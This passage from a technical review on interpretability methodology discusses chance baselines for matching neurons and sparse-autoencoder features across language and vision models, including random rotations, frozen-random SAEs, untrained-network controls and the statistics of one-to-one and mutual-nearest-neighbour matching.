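| 100 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

These values would be zero only if the layer contained no linear information about the neuron.

When the variance is uneven, the baseline can differ greatly between neurons that are equally well matched. Suppose B contains an exact copy of A's neuron, uncorrelated with the rest of its layer. If the copy accounts for 1/4,096 of the layer's variance, the best of 4,096 mixtures correlates with it at about 0.05, which is the baseline. If the copy accounts for 1% of the variance, the baseline is 0.33, and at 20% it is 0.87. At 20%, the copy contributes so much to the mixtures that some nearly duplicate it, so the excess is only 0.13 even though the match is perfect. Rescaling all neurons to the same variance before mixing them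 would avoid this, but the formula in Gurnee and colleagues mixes the activations without this step.

### Why sparse neurons have low baselines

Mixing also changes the shape of the activation distribution. A sum of many independent contributions is close to normally distributed, even if each contribution is zero almost all the time. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is 3 for a normal distribution and about 1,000 for an on-or-off neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens. A random mixture of 4,096 such neurons, firing independently, has a kurtosis of about 3.7.

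A nearly normal signal can correlate only weakly with a very sparse neuron. If the neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, the correlation is at most 0.11, even when the signal's highest values fall on exactly those tokens. The limit is 0.27 for a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens and 0.59 for one that fires on 10%. If a sparse neuron has an exact copy among 4,096 equally variable neurons, its best match is 1 before the random rotation and about 0.05 after it. The baseline formula contains only variances and correlations, so this drop comes from dilution, as the rotation spreads the copy across many signals. Dilution also gives the signals their more normal shape.

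Gurnee and colleagues report that universal neurons have strongly skewed and heavy-tailed inputs to their activation function, while the inputs of other neurons are close to normally distributed. They take the heavy tails as a sign that universal neurons respond to one specific feature. That seems right for many of the neurons they examine, but excess correlation probably also favours neurons with heavy-tailed inputs. Suppose a sparse neuron and a frequently active one both have a best-match correlation of 0.7. If their baselines are 0.05 and 0.3, their excess correlations are 0.65 and 0.4, so only the sparse neuron counts as universal. Comparing the input distributions of neurons with similar best-match correlations would show how much of the pattern comes from subtracting the baseline.

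### Hard cases for the excess

A correlation can't exceed 1, so a neuron with an average baseline of 0.5 can't have an excess above 0.5. It would fail the threshold even if every other model contained an exact copy of it. The count of universal neurons therefore leaves out neurons with high baselines even when they have real counterparts in other models.

Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it creates a different problem, because ratios become very large when the baseline is close to zero. A third option is to divide the excess by the largest excess that the neuron could have had, $(\rho-\bar\rho)/(1-\bar\rho)$, with the best match and the best mixture in place of $\rho$ and $\bar\rho$. Gröger and colleagues rescale the similarity of whole layers in the same way. Here are three invented neurons:

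| Neuron | Best match | Baseline | Difference | Ratio | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, high baseline | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Moderate match, low baseline | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.58 |
| Very weak match | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.05 |

The difference ranks the moderate match above the exact copy, and the ratio ranks even the very weak match above the exact copy. The rescaled version ranks these three sensibly, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is near 1 because its denominator is then close to zero. Publishing each neuron's best match and baseline separately seems safest, since readers can then combine them as they like.

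The subtraction works well if two networks share a space but no neurons. In the earlier example of 3,000 neurons pointing in random directions in a shared 75-dimensional space, the best match is about 0.40. Random mixtures of those neurons also point in random directions, so their best match is about the same. The excess averages zero and varies by about 0.05 from neuron to neuron for a single pair of networks, so practically no neuron would have an excess of 0.5. Two unrelated networks would also have an excess of about zero, so only the correlations before subtraction distinguish them from networks that share a space but no neurons.

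A large excess doesn't guarantee a single counterpart either. If a neuron in A is the sum of two uncorrelated, equally active neurons in B, its correlation with each is 0.71. If B's layer spreads its variance evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.11 and the excess is 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal even though its activity is split between two neurons in B. With three neurons, the excess would be 0.47, just below the threshold. An excess above 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the neuron's activity is concentrated in few neurons of the other network, but it doesn't show that the other network has the same neuron.

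The sign of the correlation can also distort the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues look for the highest positive correlation, and the random weights in a mixture can be negative. If all the neurons in a layer rise and fall together and A's neuron does the opposite, none of them correlates positively with it, but about half of the mixtures do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found this kind of effect in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all units share a direction with the same sign. Matching by signed correlation put the original axes at a disadvantage, so they used absolute correlations.

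### A Gaussian matrix or a true rotation

Gurnee and colleagues call $R$ an approximate rotation. An exact rotation keeps all distances between activation vectors, whereas $R$, a matrix with independent, normally distributed entries, stretches some directions more than others.

A Gaussian matrix approximates a random rotation very well for best-match correlations in a wide layer. The rows of both matrices point in uniformly random directions, and correlation doesn't depend on a row's length, so the correlation with any single mixture has the same distribution in both cases. The rows of a rotation are also exactly perpendicular. In a Gaussian matrix with 4,096 columns, the cosine between two rows is typically about 0.016, and this departure from perpendicular hardly changes the maximum correlation.

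In a very small layer, the choice between a rotation and a Gaussian matrix matters. Suppose a neuron's activity is a combination of the activities of two uncorrelated, equally variable neurons. A rotation gives two perpendicular mixtures of those two neurons, and at least one mixture must have a correlation of 0.71 or more in absolute value with the original neuron. A Gaussian matrix can give two nearly parallel mixtures that both have a correlation close to zero with it.

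Exact rotations are also better for measures that depend on the distances between inputs. They are easy to produce with a QR decomposition, which turns the columns of a Gaussian matrix into perpendicular unit vectors. *Flag Varieties* (2026) uses this method to create random sets of directions for GPT-2 and Llama, and their average overlap matches the theoretical value to four decimal places.

### Universal neurons during training

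Nandan and colleagues apply the same baseline to five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run. They use 5 million tokens from the Pile. The share of neurons with an excess above 0.5 rises from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%, so most universal neurons already exist a quarter of the way through training. The trend is similar at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, where the shares start at 9.58% and 2.00% and also grow by about a fifth.

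The smaller sample is probably not a serious problem for these percentages. Even if the 5 million tokens were equivalent to 5,000 independent ones, the best match among the 36,864 neurons in another model would have a correlation of only about 0.06 by chance. This estimate assumes that the neurons' activations are roughly normally distributed, and rarely active neurons could reach higher values.

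The 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues report for GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues average the excess over four models before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues apply it to each pair of models and then average the percentages. For example, a neuron with excesses of 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.25 has an average of 0.475, so it is not universal by the first method but counts as universal in two of the four pairs by the second. Many more neurons fall just below the threshold than just above it, so counting by pairs usually gives a higher percentage. The two studies also use different training checkpoints and different amounts of text.

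Nandan and colleagues find that over 80% of universal neurons are still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. Neurons in the middle layers are less stable. If universality at the two checkpoints were independent, about 5% would still be universal. But the comparison follows the same neurons through the same training runs, so high persistence may simply mean that neurons change little after the first quarter of training.

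Nandan and colleagues also find that setting the output of universal neurons to zero changes the model's predictions far more than doing the same to other neurons, with the largest effect in the first layer. This suggests that universal neurons are important to the model, but the result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have larger weights, and removing neurons with large weights should change the output more whether or not they have counterparts in other models. A control group with similar weights would be a fairer comparison. Second, Nandan and colleagues describe the control as removing all non-universal neurons. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 works almost normally without about 94% of the neurons studied, which is hard to believe.

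### Rotating the axes gradually

The random-rotation baseline is one of several tests for preferred axes, which check whether a layer's individual units matter or only the space they span. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call these possibilities the convergent basis hypothesis and the arbitrary basis hypothesis, under which separately trained networks learn similar spaces but with arbitrarily rotated axes.

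Popular measures of similarity between layers, including CKA, can't distinguish these hypotheses because rotating a layer doesn't change their values. Khosla and Williams instead match individual neurons, and allow each neuron's weight to be split among several partners so that the layers can differ in size. They draw a random rotation $Q$ and apply it by degrees, as $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the neurons unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ gives the full rotation. If the axes were arbitrary, similarity to another network would stay about the same as $\alpha$ increases, but in image classifiers it falls steadily. The drop appears in early and late layers, and between networks that differ in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images.

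One likely cause is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' values before this step would change what the network computes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) finds that the activations of a small network for recognising handwritten digits line up with the axes that the activation function acts on, but not with randomly chosen axes.

De Varda and colleagues test for preferred axes in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. No activation function fixes the axes of this vector. Their test covers 12 models from six families. For each unit in one model, they use one set of sentences to find the most correlated unit in another model, then measure that pair's correlation on different sentences. They exclude the first token because its extreme activations inflated the results.

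The average correlation is 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is only 0.021, but it is positive in all 12 comparisons. An average difference this small could come from a small advantage for every unit or a large advantage for a few. In the GPT2-medium result, for example, the 1.27% of neurons with an excess above 0.5 could add as little as 0.006 to the average over all neurons.

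The difference also grows during training. In pairs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, it averages 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 at the end. Architecture therefore contributes little, if anything. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, a common training algorithm, may be partly responsible because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones.

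### Comparisons with brains and with the best rotation

Random rotations show whether the original axes match better than arbitrary ones. De Varda and colleagues also search for the rotation that gives the best matches, which shows how much better the axes could be. One of their comparisons uses brain scans of people reading sentences and matches each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, with a single unit of a language model. The averages over all voxels in the brain's language regions are as follows.

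| Axes of the language model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Original units | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Best rotation found | 0.057 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the original units are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. The correlations are low partly because measurements of single voxels are very noisy. The original units also fall between the random and best rotations when the researchers match units with other language models or with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They call the axes "partially canonical", meaning better than arbitrary directions but far from the best ones available. They note that earlier work on sensory areas of the brain and on convolutional networks found the original axes much closer to the best rotation.

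Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, use a test that doesn't depend on one-to-one correspondence. They predict brain responses to photographs from all the units of a vision model, then refit the prediction using only the units with the largest weights. They repeat this with randomly rotated units. The rotation wouldn't affect the accuracy of a prediction from all units, but it makes a prediction from a small subset less accurate if the original model concentrates the relevant information in few units.

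Not all models pass this test, but some vision transformers do, even though their layer outputs have no activation function. When models share the same architecture, training on image captions or without labels concentrates the information more than training on labelled categories does. The results come from one representative person's scans, so they are better evidence about differences between models than about brains in general.

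Preferred axes within a network don't have to recur in other networks. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) inserts a random rotation into an image classifier with 92% accuracy and retrains it. Retraining can't undo the rotation, and accuracy drops considerably, so the network depends on its particular axes. Yet when the same paper pairs up the neurons of two separately trained networks, they correlate less than the neurons of two untrained networks, except at the narrowest widths. This is consistent with the results of Khosla and Williams, because trained neurons can match each other better than random mixtures do but less well than untrained neurons do.

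## Untrained networks and random dictionaries as baselines

If neurons in two untrained networks can match better than neurons in trained ones, part of the similarity between networks comes from something other than learning. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) also reports some best-match similarity between two untrained networks. It suggests that this happens because both networks draw their initial weights from the same distribution, so some of their many neurons will resemble each other.

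Several baselines remove learning but keep other possible causes of similarity. The weakest keeps only the size of the space and the number of candidates, and the strongest keeps everything except the training of the model itself.

### Random unit vectors

The simplest baseline replaces a dictionary's decoder directions with random unit vectors and repeats the search for matches. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, use it to check whether features recur in dictionaries of different sizes. They trained a six-layer transformer on molecules written as text, then fitted SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features to the 512-dimensional activations of each layer. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, they searched for the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in a larger dictionary.

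The average best cosine ranges from 0.41 to 0.94, depending on the layer and the sizes compared, while random vectors reach 0.15 to 0.17. The formula for random directions gives almost the same baseline, about 0.16 for 4,096 candidates and 0.17 for 8,192.

The baseline helps to interpret features that miss a threshold, whether narrowly or clearly. In the first layer, 22.7% of the 4,096 features have a cosine above 0.9 with a feature in the largest dictionary, but the average over all features is only 0.41. The other 77% must therefore average about 0.25, which is not far above chance. In the last layer, 26.7% of the 2,048 features pass 0.9, but the rest average about 0.7. Most of those remaining features have a similar feature in the larger dictionary, though not an exact copy.

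In the fifth layer, 45.1% of the smallest dictionary's features have a match with similarity above 0.9 in the middle-sized dictionary, but only 27.3% do in the largest. Varadi and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries may split broad features into narrower ones. Having more candidates can't explain the drop, since it would make matches more common.

A cosine above this baseline shows that the two directions are not independent random draws from the whole space, but they may still represent different features. Both SAEs may put most of their directions along the same few axes, which could easily produce the first layer's average of 0.25.

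A random baseline also has to have as many vectors as the dictionary it is compared with. Varadi and colleagues compare the best SAE feature for each of 31 chemical fragments with the best direction in a random rotation of the activations, and the SAE feature is more specific for 26 of them. But the rotation has 512 directions and the SAE has at least 2,048 features, so some of that advantage may come from having more candidates.

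### Random vectors with the real covariance

A stronger baseline uses random directions that vary most along the axes where the real data vary most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) estimate the covariance of a model's activations from 100,000 tokens, draw normally distributed vectors with that covariance, and scale them to length one. A best match above this baseline would show that the similarity between features comes from more than the covariance of the activations.

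For matching, the mean and covariance of the decoder directions seem better to use than those of the activations, since the directions may be spread more evenly. The vectors in *Sanity Checks* also have a mean of zero before scaling, so they leave out any direction that all features share.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Random vectors don't go through SAE training, which could itself produce similar features. Korznikov and colleagues address this by training SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values:

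- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random start. Only the rule for when each feature fires can change.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder.

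The main experiment uses the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The table shows averages over three seeds for one SAE design in the twelfth layer. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

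| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, random unit vectors | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, real covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature and predict from the description which texts activate it. The predictions were about as accurate for the best baseline (0.87) as for the trained SAE (0.90). They conclude that these scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

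The trained SAE's scores are close to those of whichever baseline does best on each measure, but no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

Matching decoder directions across seeds should separate the baselines from trained SAEs much more clearly than these scores do, since none of them is a match rate. A soft-frozen direction that has moved as far as it can is $d = 0.8u + 0.6w$, where $u$ is its random start and $w$ is the direction, perpendicular to $u$, in which it moved. A direction in a second SAE is likewise $d' = 0.8u' + 0.6w'$. If the SAEs have different seeds, $u$ and $u'$ are unrelated, so even if both features moved in exactly the same direction, their cosine would be only about $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Two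 soft-frozen SAEs should therefore have almost no matches at a threshold of 0.7, despite their good scores in the table. To reach the 42% match rate that Paulo and Belrose found, directions must move much further from their random starts.

With the same seed, the result would be misleading in the other direction. Because $u = u'$, the cosine would be about 0.64 even if the two movements were unrelated. With fully frozen decoders, it would be exactly 1 for every feature. This matters in practice because Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting values early in training, when the SAE already reconstructs most of the variance. Matches between SAEs should count as evidence of shared features only if the SAEs had independent starting values.

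The result of matching features by their activations is harder to predict. In an SAE with a frozen encoder, each feature is a random mixture of the model's activations followed by a threshold, much like the mixtures in the random-rotation baseline. Training SAEs with frozen encoders on two models and matching their features would show how much correlation comes from a shared space, the SAE's sparsity and its training procedure. *Sanity Checks* doesn't include this experiment.

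### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, and they counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

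When some features were far more frequent than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

Even the 7% is far above chance, since the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.34. The low recovery shows that good reconstruction doesn't require the true features, but we can't infer from it how often two SAEs would match each other. If two features, one from each SAE, have a cosine of 0.8 with the same true feature and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.64, which would fail a threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs could also match closely because they share an error,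 such as merging two features that often occur together.

### Where a random dictionary is good enough

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, test a random dictionary on a different kind of matching. They match items across two symbolic systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof assistants. They run each item through the language model Gemma-2-9B, encode the activations with an SAE that has 131,072 features, and give more weight to features that fire on few items. They then rank the candidates by cosine similarity. The score is the average of one divided by the correct candidate's rank, so second place counts as 0.5.

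The random dictionary has the same width and sparsity as the SAE, and both use the same weighting.

| Matching task | Random dictionary | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| C# programs to other programming languages | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Categories in two knowledge graphs (NELL to DBpedia) | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Theorems, Lean to Isabelle | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Chinese terms to English terms | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| Theorems, Lean to HOL Light | 0.349 | 0.898 |
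| Theorems, Lean to Metamath | 0.146 | 0.661 |

The random dictionary does well when the two systems look alike. Lean and Isabelle use similar notation, while Metamath looks very different from Lean. Versions of a program in different languages often share variable names, so simple word matching does well on programs too. The random dictionary probably does well in these cases because it roughly preserves which activations are close together, which is enough if similar-looking text already produces similar activations.

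Without the weighting, the SAE's score on Lean to Metamath falls to 0.095, below the random dictionary's 0.156, so which of the two scores higher depends on the scoring rule.

These scores measure how well one dictionary in one model retrieves items, so they don't give a chance level for matching features across networks. They are still a reason to test matched features on text that presents the same content in different notation. This would make it easier to distinguish pairs of features that respond to a particular symbol from pairs that respond to its meaning.

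### SAEs trained on untrained networks

The strongest of these baselines uses SAEs trained on untrained networks, with the same architecture, text, tokenization and SAE training procedure. Similarity above this level depends on the networks' training, although it could still come from a shared space rather than from matching individual features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models at initialization and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random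 noise, so the same token had a different vector each time.

Feature descriptions predicted activations about as well in the random versions of the largest model as in the trained one. The control performed close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

In random networks, a feature's strongest activations tended to be on one token or a few, but in trained networks they spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract.

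Heap and colleagues' result suggests that untrained networks could have a high match rate, though they didn't match features between networks. If an SAE finds a feature that fires only on the token "bank" in each of two random networks, the two features will have a correlation near 1. This doesn't apply to single neurons in random networks, whose responses to tokens are arbitrary, so the untrained control for Rosetta Neurons can't replace an untrained control that uses dictionary features. The two random networks also need separate random embeddings, since shared trained embeddings would reintroduce learned similarity.

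### Artefact or shared structure

Researchers disagree about how to treat similarity that appears without training, and some consider it an artefact to remove. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) argues that similar inputs produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even if the networks behave completely differently. It adjusts layer similarity for the similarity of the inputs, which makes two random image classifiers look much less alike than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case where, without such an adjustment, two random networks scored as more similar than two networks trained for the same task.

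The other view is that the similarity is real and comes from the data. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something simple, such as preserving sparse structure in its inputs, and an SAE may describe this correctly. In their toy experiments, random networks preserved this structure and appeared to strengthen it. They leave open which effect explains the results in language models.

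*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) gives evidence for both views. It compares 79 untrained vision architectures and finds that they share dimensions far more than expected by chance. The extent of sharing among untrained networks predicted accuracy at choosing the odd one out among objects ($r = 0.67$), so the shared structure has some meaning. But it barely correlated with how well models predicted activity in a brain area for recognising objects ($r = 0.06$), whereas the correlation for sharing among trained networks was $r = 0.74$.

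Much of the disagreement arises because matches are used to support different claims. Matches that also appear without training are no evidence that two networks learned the same features. But a pair of "bank" features is still a good match if the claim is only that a label for a feature in one network also fits its counterpart in another.

Even for claims about learning, subtracting the untrained match rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of features match between trained networks and 40% match between untrained ones, and all the untrained matches are single-token features. If only 10% of the trained networks' features respond to single tokens, those features can account for at most 10 of the 60 percentage points, so subtracting 40 would remove many matches that depend on training. It's better to report both rates and test the trained matches individually, for example with the shuffle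 within token types, to see which depend on context.

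## One-to-one and many-to-one matching

A match rate also depends on whether several units may share one match. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared both options on image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. They correlated the units in the same layer of two networks over the ImageNet validation images. They then matched each unit in the first network to its most correlated unit in the second, even if that unit was already matched. They also matched the units one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total correlation.

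For most units, particularly the best-matched ones, both methods gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six filters for human faces where the other uses five. One-to-one matching would then give five of the six good partners and pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

Even when units could share partners, the best correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Li and colleagues take the low values to mean that some filters are specific to one network. Their interpretation is consistent with chance similarity. The layer has 96 filters, and if the two networks shared only a space of about 60 equally used dimensions, the best match among 96 random directions would also be about 0.3.

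### Five rules on one table

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of unit $i$ in A to unit $j$ in B, with $a$ units in A and $b$ in B. These are the common rules:

- Many-to-one best match gives each unit of A the $j$ with the highest $s_{ij}$. Li and colleagues call this semi-matching.
- Optimal one-to-one assignment gives each unit of A a different partner $\pi(i)$ so that the total $\sum_i s_{i\pi(i)}$ is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this exactly, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of units.
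- Greedy one-to-one matching takes the most similar pair in the whole table, removes both units, and repeats.
- Mutual nearest neighbours are pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. Units without such a partner stay unmatched.
- Soft matching divides weight instead of forming pairs. Each unit of A has a weight of $1/a$ to give out and each unit of B receives $1/b$. The amounts $P_{ij}$ are those that give the highest $\sum_{ij} P_{ij}s_{ij}$.

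Here is a table of invented correlations on which the rules disagree.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

| Rule | Result | Average similarity | Match rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, from A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.78 | 2 of 3 |
| Best match, from B | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3, B4–A3 | 0.71 | 2 of 4 |
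| Optimal one-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| Greedy one-to-one | A1–B1, A3–B3, A2–B2 | 0.60 | 1 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 0.75 | 1 of 3 |
| Soft matching | A1: ¼ to B1, ¾ to B2; A2: ½ to B1, ½ to B3; A3: ¼ to B3, ¾ to B4 | 0.64 | half of the weight |

A1 and B1 are the most similar pair in the table, but the optimal assignment pairs B1 with A2 because A2 has no other good partner. A unit's partner under optimal assignment therefore depends on every other unit in the comparison. Greedy matching always pairs mutual nearest neighbours, because neither unit is more similar to any other candidate. At a given threshold, the greedy match rate is therefore at least as high as the rate for mutual nearest neighbours, and no higher than the many-to-one rate.

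Soft matching sends half of A2's weight to B3, although their correlation is only 0.20, because every unit in B must receive its full weight. Khosla and Williams show that soft matching gives the same result as optimal one-to-one assignment when both networks have the same number of units.

### One-to-one matching hardly lowers the chance level

In a table of independent noise, one-to-one matching removes very little chance similarity, even though it prevents units from all being matched to the same high-scoring candidate.

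Suppose that both networks have $m$ units and all $m^2$ similarities are independent standard normal numbers $X_{ij}$. The average best match then grows as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, prove that the average under the optimal assignment has the same leading term:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^m X_{i\pi(i)}\right]}{m\sqrt{2\ln m}} = 1$$

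The optimal assignment can't do better than giving every unit its best match, so the limit is at most 1. Lifshits and Tadevosian show that it is also at least 1 by going through the rows in order and giving each unit the best column that is still free. When 90% of the columns have been taken, the next unit still has $m/10$ candidates. The best of $m/10$ is only slightly lower than the best of $m$, because the best match depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

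At a realistic size of 32,768 units on each side, ruling out shared partners lowers the chance average by less than 4%. The average best match is 4.13 standard deviations above the mean when partners can be shared. When they can't, giving each row its best remaining column in turn averages about 3.89, and greedy matching from the highest pair down averages about 3.99. The optimal assignment must therefore average between 3.99 and 4.13. For decoder directions in 768 dimensions, this corresponds to an average cosine similarity between 0.143 and 0.148.

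One-to-one matching lowers the average even less when A and B differ in size. If A has 4,096 features and B has 32,768, at least seven eighths of B's features are still free when the last feature of A is matched, and the average falls by less than half a percent. *On the Properties of the Maximum of a Random Assignment Process* (2025) derives the leading term of the optimal total for such rectangular tables.

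The result also holds for noise that isn't normal. *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) lists the leading terms for several distributions, and in each case the average assigned value grows like the largest of $m$ draws. For Poisson counts, which describe chance co-firings of rare features, both grow as $\ln m/\ln\ln m$.

Pure noise can have an almost unique best pairing, so a pairing that stays the same when a researcher changes the algorithm slightly isn't evidence of real matches. *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) recounts a theorem by David Aldous that, when costs are random, every near-optimal assignment agrees with the optimal one on all but a small proportion of pairs.

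### Mutual nearest neighbours in noise

Mutual nearest neighbours look like a stricter test, but they are very common in independent noise. A similarity $s_{ij}$ belongs to a mutual pair if it is the largest number in both its row and its column. The row and column together contain $a+b-1$ numbers, and each is equally likely to be the largest. With $ab$ places in the table, the expected number of mutual pairs is

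$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

For two networks of equal size, noise would put about half the units in mutual pairs on average. With 4,096 features in A and 32,768 in B, it would give an average of 3,641 mutual pairs, which include 89% of the features in A. The small table above has two mutual pairs, the same as the average from noise.

The fraction of units that form mutual pairs by chance depends only on the ranking of the similarities, not on their size. Using a thousand times more text would make all the chance correlations smaller, but about half the units would still be in mutual pairs.

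Mutual pairs also have higher chance similarity than ordinary best matches, because a mutual pair's similarity is the largest of $a+b-1$ values, while a best match's is the largest of only $b$. With 32,768 features on both sides and 768 dimensions, the average cosine is 0.154 for mutual pairs and 0.148 for best matches.

A similarity threshold solves this problem, but the share of units matched by chance then depends almost entirely on the threshold. Let $\Lambda$ be the expected number of unrelated candidates above the threshold for each unit, with equally many units on both sides. The share of units with a chance match is $1-e^{-\Lambda}$ under many-to-one matching and $(1-e^{-2\Lambda})/2$ for mutual nearest neighbours. Under greedy matching it is $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, because each new pair needs two units that are still free. The table gives the values for 32,768 random directions on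 each side in 768 dimensions.

| Cosine threshold | $\Lambda$ | Many-to-one | Greedy one-to-one | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.123 | 10 | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.144 | 1 | 63% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.167 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The three rules accept very different numbers of chance matches at thresholds where most matches are false. At a threshold strict enough to be useful, chance matches are so rare that two of them hardly ever involve the same unit, and all three rules accept nearly the same number. Choosing a stricter rule therefore can't make up for a threshold that is too low.

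### Why shuffled networks have so few mutual pairs

Shuffling the inputs in the Rosetta Neuron study left only 20 to 100 mutual pairs, because the neurons within each network are correlated. If the noise had been independent, tens of thousands of pairs or more should have remained.

Suppose each network's neurons form 100 groups, and the neurons in each group are near-copies of one signal. After the shuffle, the two networks have 100 × 100 chance correlations between groups, which gives about 50 mutual pairs of groups. Within such a pair, one of B's copies happens to correlate slightly better than the others with the signal A's copies share. That copy is then the best match for nearly all of A's copies, but it can have only one best match itself, so the two groups contribute about one mutual pair of neurons, however large the groups are.

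A unit that is the best match for many others is called a hub. By the same formula, two networks with 40 to 200 independent groups each would give 20 to 100 mutual pairs. Real neurons don't fall into such neat groups, so these numbers aren't an estimate of anything in the models. But the example shows why the count could stay low as the models grew, because adding neurons that vary together with existing ones doesn't add many mutual pairs.

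Hubs are easy to find by counting how often each unit of B is a best match. In independent noise with equally many units on both sides, about 37% of B's units are never matched, another 37% are matched once, and the most frequently matched of 32,768 is matched about seven times. A unit matched by hundreds of others is a hub. Some hubs reflect a real broad feature that many narrow ones resemble, and others reflect a common signal such as position in the text.

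Hubs affect the chance level for mutual pairs, so neither the formula for independent noise nor a null made for a different matching rule gives the right value. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries scored the same way. In SAEs trained with little compute, the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of this null even though reconstruction appeared to have converged.

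### Where the rules agree

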